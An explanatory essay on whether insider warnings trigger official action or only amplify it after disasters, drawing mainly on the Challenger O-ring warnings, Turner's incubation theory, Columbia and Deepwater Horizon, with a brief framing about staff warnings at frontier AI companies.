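# Insider warnings that gain force only after a disaster, and what they suggest about alarm from inside AI companies

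## What it means for a warning to gain force only after a disaster

Investigators of industrial and engineering disasters often find that someone inside the organisation had warned of the danger, sometimes in writing or more than once, and that managers did little about it. After the deaths, the warning became evidence and officials took it seriously. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the contractor that built its booster rockets had argued against launching in the cold, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of such a loss in a memorandum six months earlier. After the accident, NASA grounded the fleet, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who decided to launch would very probably have decided otherwise had they known all the facts.

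Employees of artificial intelligence companies have also begun to issue warnings. Can these warnings move a government to act by themselves, or do they mainly strengthen its response after an AI system has done visible harm? If governments listen to insiders only after an incident, the warnings can still be useful against dangers that first appear as small accidents, but not against a danger whose first accident is irreparable.

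Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their staff work with a model before anyone outside does, including versions without the safeguards of the released product. They read the raw results of internal tests and see how the model behaves when colleagues use it for their own work, and some of them know which tests the company cut short to meet a deadline. A government with no inspectors inside the company learns these things when the company or an employee reports them. But a researcher on one team may know little of what another team has found, and many AI warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the person giving the warning is making a forecast and has no measurements to show.

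### The terms, applied to one chemical plant

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant measures the wall of a chlorine tank and finds that corrosion has removed a third of its thickness. She writes to the plant manager that the tank may burst and that he should empty it. Her letter is an **insider warning**, a statement of danger made to managers, a regulator or the public by someone whose work gives them knowledge that outsiders lack. A neighbour who complains about the smell may be just as right, but his complaint is a different kind of evidence because he has no access to the tank.

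The **force** of a warning is its effect on what people with power do, as distinct from the attention it gets. If a newspaper prints an engineer's letter warning about a tank and a legislator reads it aloud in the chamber, but the tank stays in service, the letter has had no force. If the letter leads the manager to quietly empty the tank the next morning, it has had force, even though few people heard about it.

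**Level of response** means how far official action went, which the phrase "the government responded" doesn't specify. At a low level, a safety agency might hold a hearing on the tank or send the company a letter. At a middle level, it might open a formal inquiry and demand the maintenance records. At a higher level, it might issue a binding rule that every plant measure its tank walls once a year, or order this plant to stop operating. A warning can have force at a low level and none at a higher one, which is probably the most common result and the easiest to misreport.

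An order to stop requires **stop authority**, the legal or practical power to halt a launch, a plant or a training run (the long computation in which an AI model learns from data). The engineer doesn't have it, but the plant manager does, and so does the state inspector if the statute allows her to close a plant. A shift operator who controls the valve has it in practice, as long as nobody overrules him. If the letter reaches only people without stop authority, they must persuade someone who has it, and the warning can be dropped at each step.

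If a crack opens in the tank during a heatwave but stops short of the weld, that is a **near miss**, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. If a seam leaks and two workers go to hospital, that is an **incident**, an event in which a system does real but limited harm or breaks out of its intended bounds. If the tank bursts at noon beside a main road, that is a disaster and also a **focusing event**, a sudden, harmful and visible event that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. A disaster that kills more people may still not be a focusing event. For example, the same plant could poison a well over twenty years and kill more people than the burst tank, without everybody finding out at once.

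The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how natural disasters and industrial accidents affect politics. According to his 1998 paper, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, most such "focusing events" change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and interest groups then work either to widen the issue or to contain it. An issue on the agenda has officials' attention, but that alone does not give a warning force.

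### Trigger or amplifier

A warning is a **trigger** if the official action would not have happened without it but would have happened without an incident. It is an **amplifier** if it makes the response to an incident larger, faster or different in content. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the warning would have led to the action if the incident had not happened, and whether the action after the incident would have been the same if nobody had given a warning.

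In the chlorine tank example, the engineer's letter is a trigger if the inspector reads it in March and orders the company to empty the tank in April, before anything has leaked. In another version, the inspector does nothing, the tank bursts in May, and she closes the plant, as she would close any plant with a burst tank. Lawmakers then find the letter in the manager's files and pass a law protecting engineers who report corrosion. In this version the letter is an amplifier because it led to the law, though it had no effect on the closure. If the letter comes to light only years later, long after the closure and the new rules are settled, it is neither a trigger nor an amplifier, even if it predicted the burst accurately.

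The test therefore applies to each official action separately. Asking whether "the warnings worked" in a famous case is usually too broad.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the seam leaks at night, the manager conceals it, and the engineer tells the regulator. On these definitions she is a very powerful amplifier, because the leak prompted her warning and the inspector is responding to the leak. She resembles a trigger in that officials would not have acted without her. The distinction still matters, because her case doesn't show that officials will act before anything has gone wrong.

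It is harder to tell whether a warning had any effect when a disaster falls between the warning and the response. Suppose an insider's letter about a plant's faulty seam arrives in March, the agency opens a slow inquiry in April, the seam leaks in May, and the agency closes the plant in June. The letter plainly triggered the inquiry, but the dates alone don't show whether it contributed to the closure. That depends on facts such as whether a draft closure order existed before the leak, or what the agency did after similar leaks at plants where nobody had warned. These facts help estimate whether the agency would have closed the plant without the leak or without the letter, but neither can be known for certain.

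### What accident inquiries leave out

Warnings and disasters can combine in four ways.

| | A disaster happens | No disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| **An insider warned** | The tank bursts, and investigators find the letter | The manager repairs the tank; or he ignores the letter and the tank holds |
| **No insider warned** | The tank bursts, and nobody had measured the wall | The plant runs for years without trouble |

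Governments appoint inquiries after disasters, so nearly everything that inquiries can teach comes from cases that ended in disaster. Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), used a statistical term for this problem. He called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine systems that failed but not systems with the same characteristics that didn't. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* reproduces the passage.

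This is a serious loss for the question of triggers, because every insider warning that prevented a disaster sits in the upper right of the table. The same cell also contains false alarms and correct warnings that were ignored without a disaster following. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. If an engineer warns that a tank is corroded and it is repaired, nobody can prove afterwards that it would have burst. She may have prevented a disaster or misread her gauge. Anyone who wants to know how often warnings are correct needs a count of the false alarms, and inquiries do not collect one.

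Engineers who study accident precursors have run into the same gap. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines precursors as steps that are necessary for a given accident but have so far occurred without it. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* uses the airliner Concorde as an example. Its recorded precursors were take-offs with debris on the runway, burst tyres, or both, but there may also have been take-offs over debris that nobody recorded because nothing went wrong. Without a count of those, an analyst can't calculate how often take-offs over debris end in an accident.

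In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes took three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that had chosen their cases by outcome and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to it. The conclusions changed in all three. Likewise, a scholar who finds a worried memo in the files of each of ten exploded plants has not shown that such memos predict explosions, because plants that never exploded may have just as many.

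Hindsight also distorts the left-hand column of the table. After a tank bursts, investigators read the file on that tank and not the files on the forty others that somebody also worried about. They can then mistake a vague remark for a warning, and so place a disaster in the upper left of the table when it belongs in the lower left, with those that had no warning. According to *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, precursors can seem so obvious in hindsight that it is hard to understand why nobody acted on them, whereas people at the time had to pick them out from everything else and decide which mattered.

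One good case among famous disasters is still enough to show that a specific, well-informed warning can reach people with power and fail, and an inquiry with access to documents can often show where it failed. Such cases are also good evidence on amplifiers, since both the incident and the response can be examined. They cannot show how often organisations ignore their engineers, and by their nature they include almost no warnings that succeeded in time.

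### Turner's incubation period

The most influential account of what happens to danger signs before a disaster comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that the disasters shared several features, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and a tendency to play down emerging danger. His book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. His theory draws on more than those three cases. Choo (2008) reports in *Organizational disasters* that Turner analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years.

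Turner described disasters as a sequence. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During an **incubation period**, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people fail to notice them or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the mismatch, and the disaster begins. Rescue and hurried first adjustments come next. Over a longer period, the inquiry reports and the organisation or the wider society revises its beliefs.

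The last part of the sequence partly explains why warnings gain force late. Before the disaster, the problem is what Turner called ill-structured. The tank wall is one worry among hundreds, and people disagree about whether it is a question of metallurgy, maintenance budgets or one nervous engineer. The inquiry's recommendations turn it into a well-structured problem with a known cause and an obvious remedy. People reading the same letter from the engineer now know exactly which problem it was about.

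*Disaster Incubation*, by Ansell, gives five reasons people don't use the information sooner, which the sociologist Andrew Hopkins drew from Turner's work. Each has a counterpart at the chemical plant. Perhaps nobody measured the wall, or someone measured it but did not understand what the number meant. One department may have known the thickness and another the pressure, but no one put the two together. The manager may have understood but not wanted to send bad news to head office. Or the company's reporting form may have had no place for a tank that was legal but dangerous. Ansell also discusses Turner's idea alongside Diane Vaughan's **normalization of deviance**, her term for the way a group comes to accept a known anomaly as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

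The Aberfan disaster is a clear example of incubation. In October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid onto a village in South Wales and killed 144 people, most of them children. Decades earlier someone had prepared an illustrated memorandum called "The Sliding of Colliery Rubbish Tips". The inquiry's account, reproduced by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016), describes the memorandum as full of common sense and judges that there would probably have been no disaster if people had heeded its warnings. An engineer gave a copy to his son, who later held a senior post at the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines. The copy was put in a drawer and forgotten until 1965. One tip at Aberfan had already slid in 1944, and according to the University of Oxford, the inquiry found that the Board had placed a tip on top of springs marked on an Ordnance Survey map.

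The warning in that memorandum went missing; nobody overruled it. This points to a limit in Turner's idea for the present purpose. His incubation period covers signs that people do not perceive or do not understand. If the only cause is that people recognised a warning and responded badly, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, the event is more likely to be an accident than a disaster in his sense. Yet many insiders complain that their superiors understood them perfectly well and went ahead. Turner did recognise the role of power, observing that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise. Another limit is that his evidence came from inquiries into things that had gone wrong, so it offers little insight into organisations in which signs of danger piled up and someone dealt with them.

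Choo puts overruled warnings in a separate category, which he calls risk denial. The warning often comes as a formal report or letter, and its recipients discount it. At Barings Bank in 1994, an internal audit found that the trader Nick Leeson controlled both the trading desk and the office that settled its accounts, and recommended separating the two roles. Several senior executives saw the report but had still not separated the roles when Leeson's losses bankrupted the bank in February 1995. Choo distinguishes this from structural impediment, in which people recognise a warning but rules and reporting lines severely hamper their response. His example is the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Managers turned down three requests for pictures of possible damage to the shuttle in orbit, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

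A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Better filing would have helped with the Aberfan memorandum but would have made no difference at Barings, where the right people had read the report. Challenger had elements of both failures. Project managers heard the engineers' objections and went ahead, while the more senior officials who approved the launch did not know about them.

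## Challenger: the warnings and the inquiry

The engineers who objected to Challenger's launch were worried about a rubber seal in the shuttle's booster rockets. People inside the programme had been writing memos about that seal for more than eight years. The first to do so worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and objected to a design by the contractor, Morton Thiokol of Utah.

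### How the joint worked

Each booster stood 149 feet tall. Thiokol shipped it in cylindrical segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The connections they made there were called field joints. The rim of one segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel on the next (the clevis), and 177 steel pins held the two together, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

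The designers intended the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the rings and compress the air in front of it, forcing the first ring (the primary) into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary would seal in the same way. They also expected the pressure to press the metal surfaces together. When engineers filled a motor case with water at one and a half times its working pressure in 1977, the tang and clevis instead bent apart by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch.

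The rings therefore had to spring outwards and follow the metal within a fraction of a second as the gap opened. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, that it was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and that its chances after that were slight. The argument about cold weather concerned this timing. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly, so the primary ring might seal late, when the secondary could no longer be relied on to take over. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

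### Eight years of memoranda

Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, studied the water test and reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memoranda, which his branch chief signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Ray also visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff told him that the gap was larger than any in their experience and that NASA should consider another type of seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found no reply to either memorandum, and Thiokol apparently never saw them.

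After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 53 thousandths of an inch. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings. The review before the next flight did not cover the damage. Further tests led Marshall to reclassify the joint in December 1982 as a part without a dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver the following March. Several of them continued to believe that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

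When erosion returned in February 1984, Thiokol had already calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still held pressure. Managers approved the next flights on this basis, now expecting some damage. The margin was about 5 per cent, and the calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed when the jet struck it.

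In January 1985 a shuttle flew after a cold spell, with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature yet. In two field joints, gas got past the primary ring before it sealed, a problem engineers call blow-by, and blackened the grease behind the ring. Heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the same thing might happen on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, took an 18-page analysis to one review. NASA's most senior reviewers later saw only a single chart on the problem, which did not mention temperature.

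Thiokol then tested the rubber on a bench, squeezing a ring between two plates and pulling them apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

In June 1985 technicians opened a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April and found that its primary O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded the ring by 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had then eroded the secondary ring. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or could give good reasons why it would not recur. He had identified the right danger and had the authority to stop launches, but he then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. His superiors in the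 shuttle programme did not know that it existed.

Boisjoly wrote his memorandum to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. He called flying without fear of failure a mistake. If a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, he wrote, its success would be "a jump ball", and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He said an unofficial team set up twelve days earlier was practically nonexistent, and he asked for people to work on the seal full time.

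In his memorandum, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly did not mention cold or ask Thiokol to stop the flights. Later accounts often describe it differently. Space.com's obituary, *Roger Boisjoly, Engineer Who Warned of Challenger Shuttle Disaster, Dies at 73*, calls it a warning about freezing temperatures, which may be a small case of hindsight bias.

The memorandum, or the worry behind it, seems to have had some effect. On 20 August Lund announced a task force of five full-time members to work on the seals. But the day before, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that the weak secondary seal was a critical matter and that it was safe to continue flying. By October the team was in trouble. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that the company was delaying the team "by every possible means". Three days later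 Boisjoly wrote that even NASA could see that somebody was blocking the team's work.

By December Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He said so to other members of the task force but, as he admitted to the Commission, "not to the right people". That month Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, testified that he had proposed this because Marshall had asked for it. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but the constraint did not come up in the review of Challenger's readiness because of it.

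### The night of 27 January 1986

Ebeling learned early in the afternoon that forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F at the launch site, and he called the seal engineers together. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project for Thiokol and was in Florida for the launch, told them to prepare charts and recommend a launch temperature. He wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision. The engineers had about six hours before the main telephone conference with NASA began at 8.45 p.m. Eastern time.

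Boisjoly explained the problem of timing, and Lund presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the January damage had been much worse. He had the photographs but no further data.

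Mulloy argued that the charts did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the joint. A ring had sealed in two tests with pressurised gas at 30°F, though in a test fixture rather than a real joint. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, because NASA might then have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Boisjoly said that, as far as he knew, the first recommendation was unanimous. If Thiokol had kept to it, the engineers' warning would in all likelihood have led NASA to postpone the flight.

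Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another seal engineer, walked up to the executives and sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs again. Both men stopped when they saw that the executives were not persuaded. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then said the company had to make a management decision, and he asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives present agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could still seal after losing far more material than any ring had lost in a field joint, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary did not seal.

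Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and that its $800 million contract was up for renewal in 1986.

Lund gave the Commission a different explanation for changing his mind. He said that in earlier reviews he had always had to persuade Marshall that the motor was ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove it would fail, and he could not. The engineers had strong reasons to think the risk was higher than usual, but nobody could have supplied such a proof the night before a launch.

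When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Russell, who was in the room in Utah, told Michigan Public forty years later that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view. McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the motor fly outside the temperatures the company had qualified it for.

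At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They told him that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals an issue for his own level of management and that his level had resolved it. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

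### What the flight record showed about cold

The managers who discussed temperature that night looked only at the flights with O-ring damage. Those flights had launched at 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious link between temperature and damage. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage, which revealed the link.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights before Challenger | Flights with damage to field-joint O-rings |
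|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F to 81°F | 20 | 3 |

Challenger launched at 31°F. All four of the coldest earlier flights had been damaged, compared with three of the nineteen warmer flights with known results. A twentieth warmer flight is excluded because its boosters sank. If the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 23 with known results, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 250. The managers left out the undamaged flights and so chose their cases by outcome, the same error that Geddes found in political science.

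The damage could also have come from the way technicians tested the joints. After assembling a joint, they pumped air between the rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas later formed jets. NASA raised the test pressure in field joints to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, and all four of the cold flights came after that change, so an engineer could reasonably have blamed the test. The Commission's flight-by-flight figures allow a rough check. Among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage in the field joints, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. The effect of cold still appears among these flights, though their number is small.

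Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a full statistical analysis in 1989, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some condition. In its simplest form the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

where p is the probability that a given field joint shows damage, t is the temperature, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the record of the 23 flights. If b is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence that it did. Since a damaged ring may still seal, they needed a further risk assessment to get from damage to the loss of a joint. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

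These figures are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, and a curve fitted to one range may be wrong outside it. If 13 per cent is about right, Challenger had about a six in seven chance of reaching orbit, in which case Boisjoly's warning would have looked like a false alarm. The estimated risk at 60°F, one in fifty, is still very high for a vehicle with people on board, so waiting for a warm day would have left a serious danger in place. Repairing the joint, which Boisjoly had asked for in July, would have reduced the risk on every flight.

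Nobody on the call that night had such an estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames this partly on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything". After the accident, a National Academies committee auditing NASA's hazard analysis used the O-rings as a worked example of what probabilistic methods could do.

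Edward Tufte, an American specialist in data visualization, put much of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had the right theory and evidence but presented them badly. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew one that did, extending the temperature scale down to the launch forecast, and the danger looks obvious on it.

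Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They argued that he had plotted the wrong effect, mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, and used temperatures the engineers did not have that night. Their objection about the effect is a good one. Tufte combined different kinds of damage in one index, while the engineers feared blow-by, which happens when a ring seals too late. According to the Commission's figures, only two earlier flights had suffered blow-by in a field joint, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so a chart of those two points would have helped Mulloy as much as Boisjoly.

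Tufte's charge therefore seems unfair as a criticism of six hours' work, but it is harder to dismiss for the year before. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, yet in the following eleven months neither the company nor NASA assembled the full history of damage and temperature. The Commission criticised both for this. The engineers had asked for more data on how the rubber behaved in the cold and had not received it, but anyone with the time and authority could have compiled the existing flight record.

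### Ignored, or accepted by everyone?

In the usual telling, managers ignored a clear warning. The Los Angeles Times' *The Challenger* (1986) printed extracts from the Commission's report under the heading "An Avoidable Tragedy". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

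The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she developed the idea of normalization of deviance. She argued that engineers and managers had come to accept the damage together, through the ordinary procedures of flight review. Each time they found an anomaly, they studied it, judged it to be within a tolerable limit and recorded their reasons. After the next safe flight, that limit became the starting point for the next decision. In her account, the managers on the telephone were following the usual rules for technical argument, and the case against launching looked weak by those rules.

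Much of the testimony supports her. A Thiokol engineer wrote the justification for flying with a single dependable ring. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the rings' performance in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly. McDonald, who argued against the launch longer than anyone, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Even on the night itself, by Hardy's account, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider that the secondary ring was in a position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. By the time people at Marshall heard that Thiokol now considered 53°F the limit, the company had been calling the same condition acceptable for a year.

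Vaughan's account explains well why the shuttle was still flying with this joint in January 1986. It explains less well why Ray rejected the design in 1977 and was still disputing Thiokol's measurements in 1984, or why Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors. As Boisjoly remembered it, nobody in the room in Utah who was not a manager spoke in favour of launching. After the customer objected, the executives overruled a recommendation that their own vice president of engineering had just presented. Normalization may have made that easier, but identifiable people made the decision after hearing the objection to launching.

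There is also some truth in the idea that the warning got lost on its way up. Teitel, writing for History.com, compares the process to a game of broken telephone. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the concern, and the director of Marshall said he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Such claims were easy to make after seven people had died. Still, a written rule sending any contractor's objection to the launch director would have given the engineers one more chance to make their case, to someone less closely concerned with the renewal of Thiokol's contract.

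### How the warnings reached the inquiry

The engineers' objections might have stayed hidden for some time after the accident. At the Commission's first public hearing, on 6 February 1986, a manager from Marshall mentioned some concern about the cold and testified that Thiokol had recommended the launch. At a closed hearing four days later, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded the temperature was not a problem. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

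Rogers asked McDonald whether the company had ever changed its mind. McDonald said it had, after NASA found the temperature data "inconclusive", according to a transcript the Rogers Commission later published. On 14 February Boisjoly told the commissioners about the task force and his warning of the previous July. Six days later National Public Radio (NPR) broadcast an account of the teleconference from two engineers, whom it identified many years later as Boisjoly and Ebeling. Public testimony followed within the week, and NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' case because the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

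By the test set out earlier, the warnings were amplifiers. NASA would have grounded the shuttle after the accident even if nobody had written a memorandum, and investigators would probably have traced the cause to the joint from photographs and wreckage. McDonald and Boisjoly changed the inquiry's focus by enabling the Commission to examine how NASA had decided to launch. The Commission devoted a chapter to that decision as a contributing cause, and NASA later changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own inquiry, at which Boisjoly also testified.

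The shuttle did not fly again until 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident. By then Thiokol had redesigned the joint, adding a metal lip to stop the gap from opening, a third O-ring, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. These changes went further than any the task force had obtained in 1985.

Thiokol demoted McDonald for speaking out, but reversed the demotion after members of Congress vowed that the company would never receive another NASA contract if it punished the engineers. He then led the redesign. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* says that McDonald's career was destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with Michigan Public's account of his reinstatement and his remark that the redesign was "the best therapy in the world".

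Boisjoly fared worse. Neighbours and colleagues shunned him, and he said in 1988 that the experience had destroyed his career and his life. He believed that NASA had tried to keep him out of the industry. He later worked as a forensic engineer and gave more than 550 lectures, many of them on engineering ethics. In 1988 he received an award for scientific freedom and responsibility from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A Thiokol engineer looking at the two men in 1987 could have concluded that engineers who raised warnings might lose their profession even if a disaster proved them right, and that protection depended on Congress taking an interest.

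### Columbia

In his 1987 article *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly doubted that the two organisations had changed enough. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During its launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a matter of maintenance between flights. Engineers feared that this piece had done serious damage, so they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, and its crew of seven died.

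The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, compared the accident with Challenger at length. Managers had again grown used to a known anomaly, and engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures they had been asking for. The board blamed, among other things, "organizational barriers that prevented effective communication of critical safety information", as quoted by Michigan Public.

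Challenger is a stronger example of an insider warning than Columbia. Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended against a launch and gave a minimum temperature, while the Columbia engineers were asking for information and did not yet know whether the wing had a hole in it. The shuttle had also flown safely 87 times since its return to service, so caution had had a long time to fade. Still, the reform after Challenger was meant to help engineers who had a worry but no proof.

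The repair to the hardware lasted much better than NASA's new procedures for hearing dissent. The redesigned booster joint caused no accidents in the shuttle's remaining 23 years of flights. The procedures had been in force for less than 15 years when managers refused the Columbia engineers the pictures they had requested. After that second loss, NASA set up a training programme on the lessons of both accidents. Thousands of its employees and contractors have attended. Russell has been speaking to NASA's mission managers about Challenger since April 2025, and he says they face the same pressure to launch.

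## Deepwater Horizon and the Titan submersible: scattered and formal warnings

The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch warned about a specific part, temperature and flight. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had many worries in the spring of 2010, but nobody seems to have predicted that the well would blow out. At OceanGate, the American company that built the Titan submersible, one director inspected the hull in 2018, wrote down what was wrong with it, and complained to a federal agency after the company fired him.

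### What people on the rig had reported

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP leased from Transocean, was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, as the crew prepared to seal the well, oil and gas surged up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

The month before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, consultants from Lloyd's Register asked the crew about safety. Lloyd's Register later told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned the work to understand its own safety culture. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010), many workers were concerned about safety practices and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. Some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One pointed out that the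 rig had not been in dry dock in nine years.

Workers felt able to raise problems that people on the rig could fix, but thought it risky to raise ones that needed a decision from managers in Houston. If they acted on that belief, the people who could pay for repairs were the least likely to hear about the hazards that cost the most to fix. Still, the consultants judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management".

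Transocean had also ordered an assessment of the rig's equipment, including the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should close off a well in an emergency. The assessment found that many of the preventer's key components had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for an inspection every three to five years. This comes closer to a specific warning, because the blowout preventer failed to seal the well on 20 April. Investigators later found faulty wiring in its controls, which a thorough inspection might have caught. But they also found that drill pipe had bent inside it during the blowout, which no inspection could have prevented.

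The year before the survey, the British safety regulator inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea. It praised the training there but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to a leaked report described by SHP, a health and safety magazine. None of those four rigs suffered a disaster like Macondo. A frightened crew is a reason to worry about a rig, but if several of a company's rigs have frightened crews, a manager can't tell from the fear alone which rig is about to explode.

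### BP's own reviews

BP's executives had received warnings too, mostly about Alaska. In June 2010 the news organisation ProPublica described confidential reviews that outside experts, lawyers and an internal committee had done between 2001 and 2007. The first review found that BP had neglected emergency shutoff valves and gas detectors at the Prudhoe Bay oilfield. In 2004 a law firm warned that corrosion endangered operations there and that managors had intimidated workers who raised concerns. In March 2006 more than 200,000 gallons of oil leaked from a corroded pipe at the same field.

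These were good warnings about Alaskan pipelines, but they gave much less information about a well in the Gulf, four thousand miles away and under different managers. ProPublica noted that the neglected valves and detectors were similar to devices that might have helped on the Deepwater Horizon, though that similarity was visible only after the disaster.

Speaking up remained risky after the 2006 spill. Five months later Stuart Sneed, a technician for a BP contractor, found a crack in an oil line and stopped colleagues who were grinding metal nearby. His supervisor scolded him, then asked other staff for complaints that would justify firing him. Sneed lost his job within about two weeks. BP's investigators later confirmed his account of the crack, and most of the workers they interviewed said he was probably the most careful technician at the oil field.

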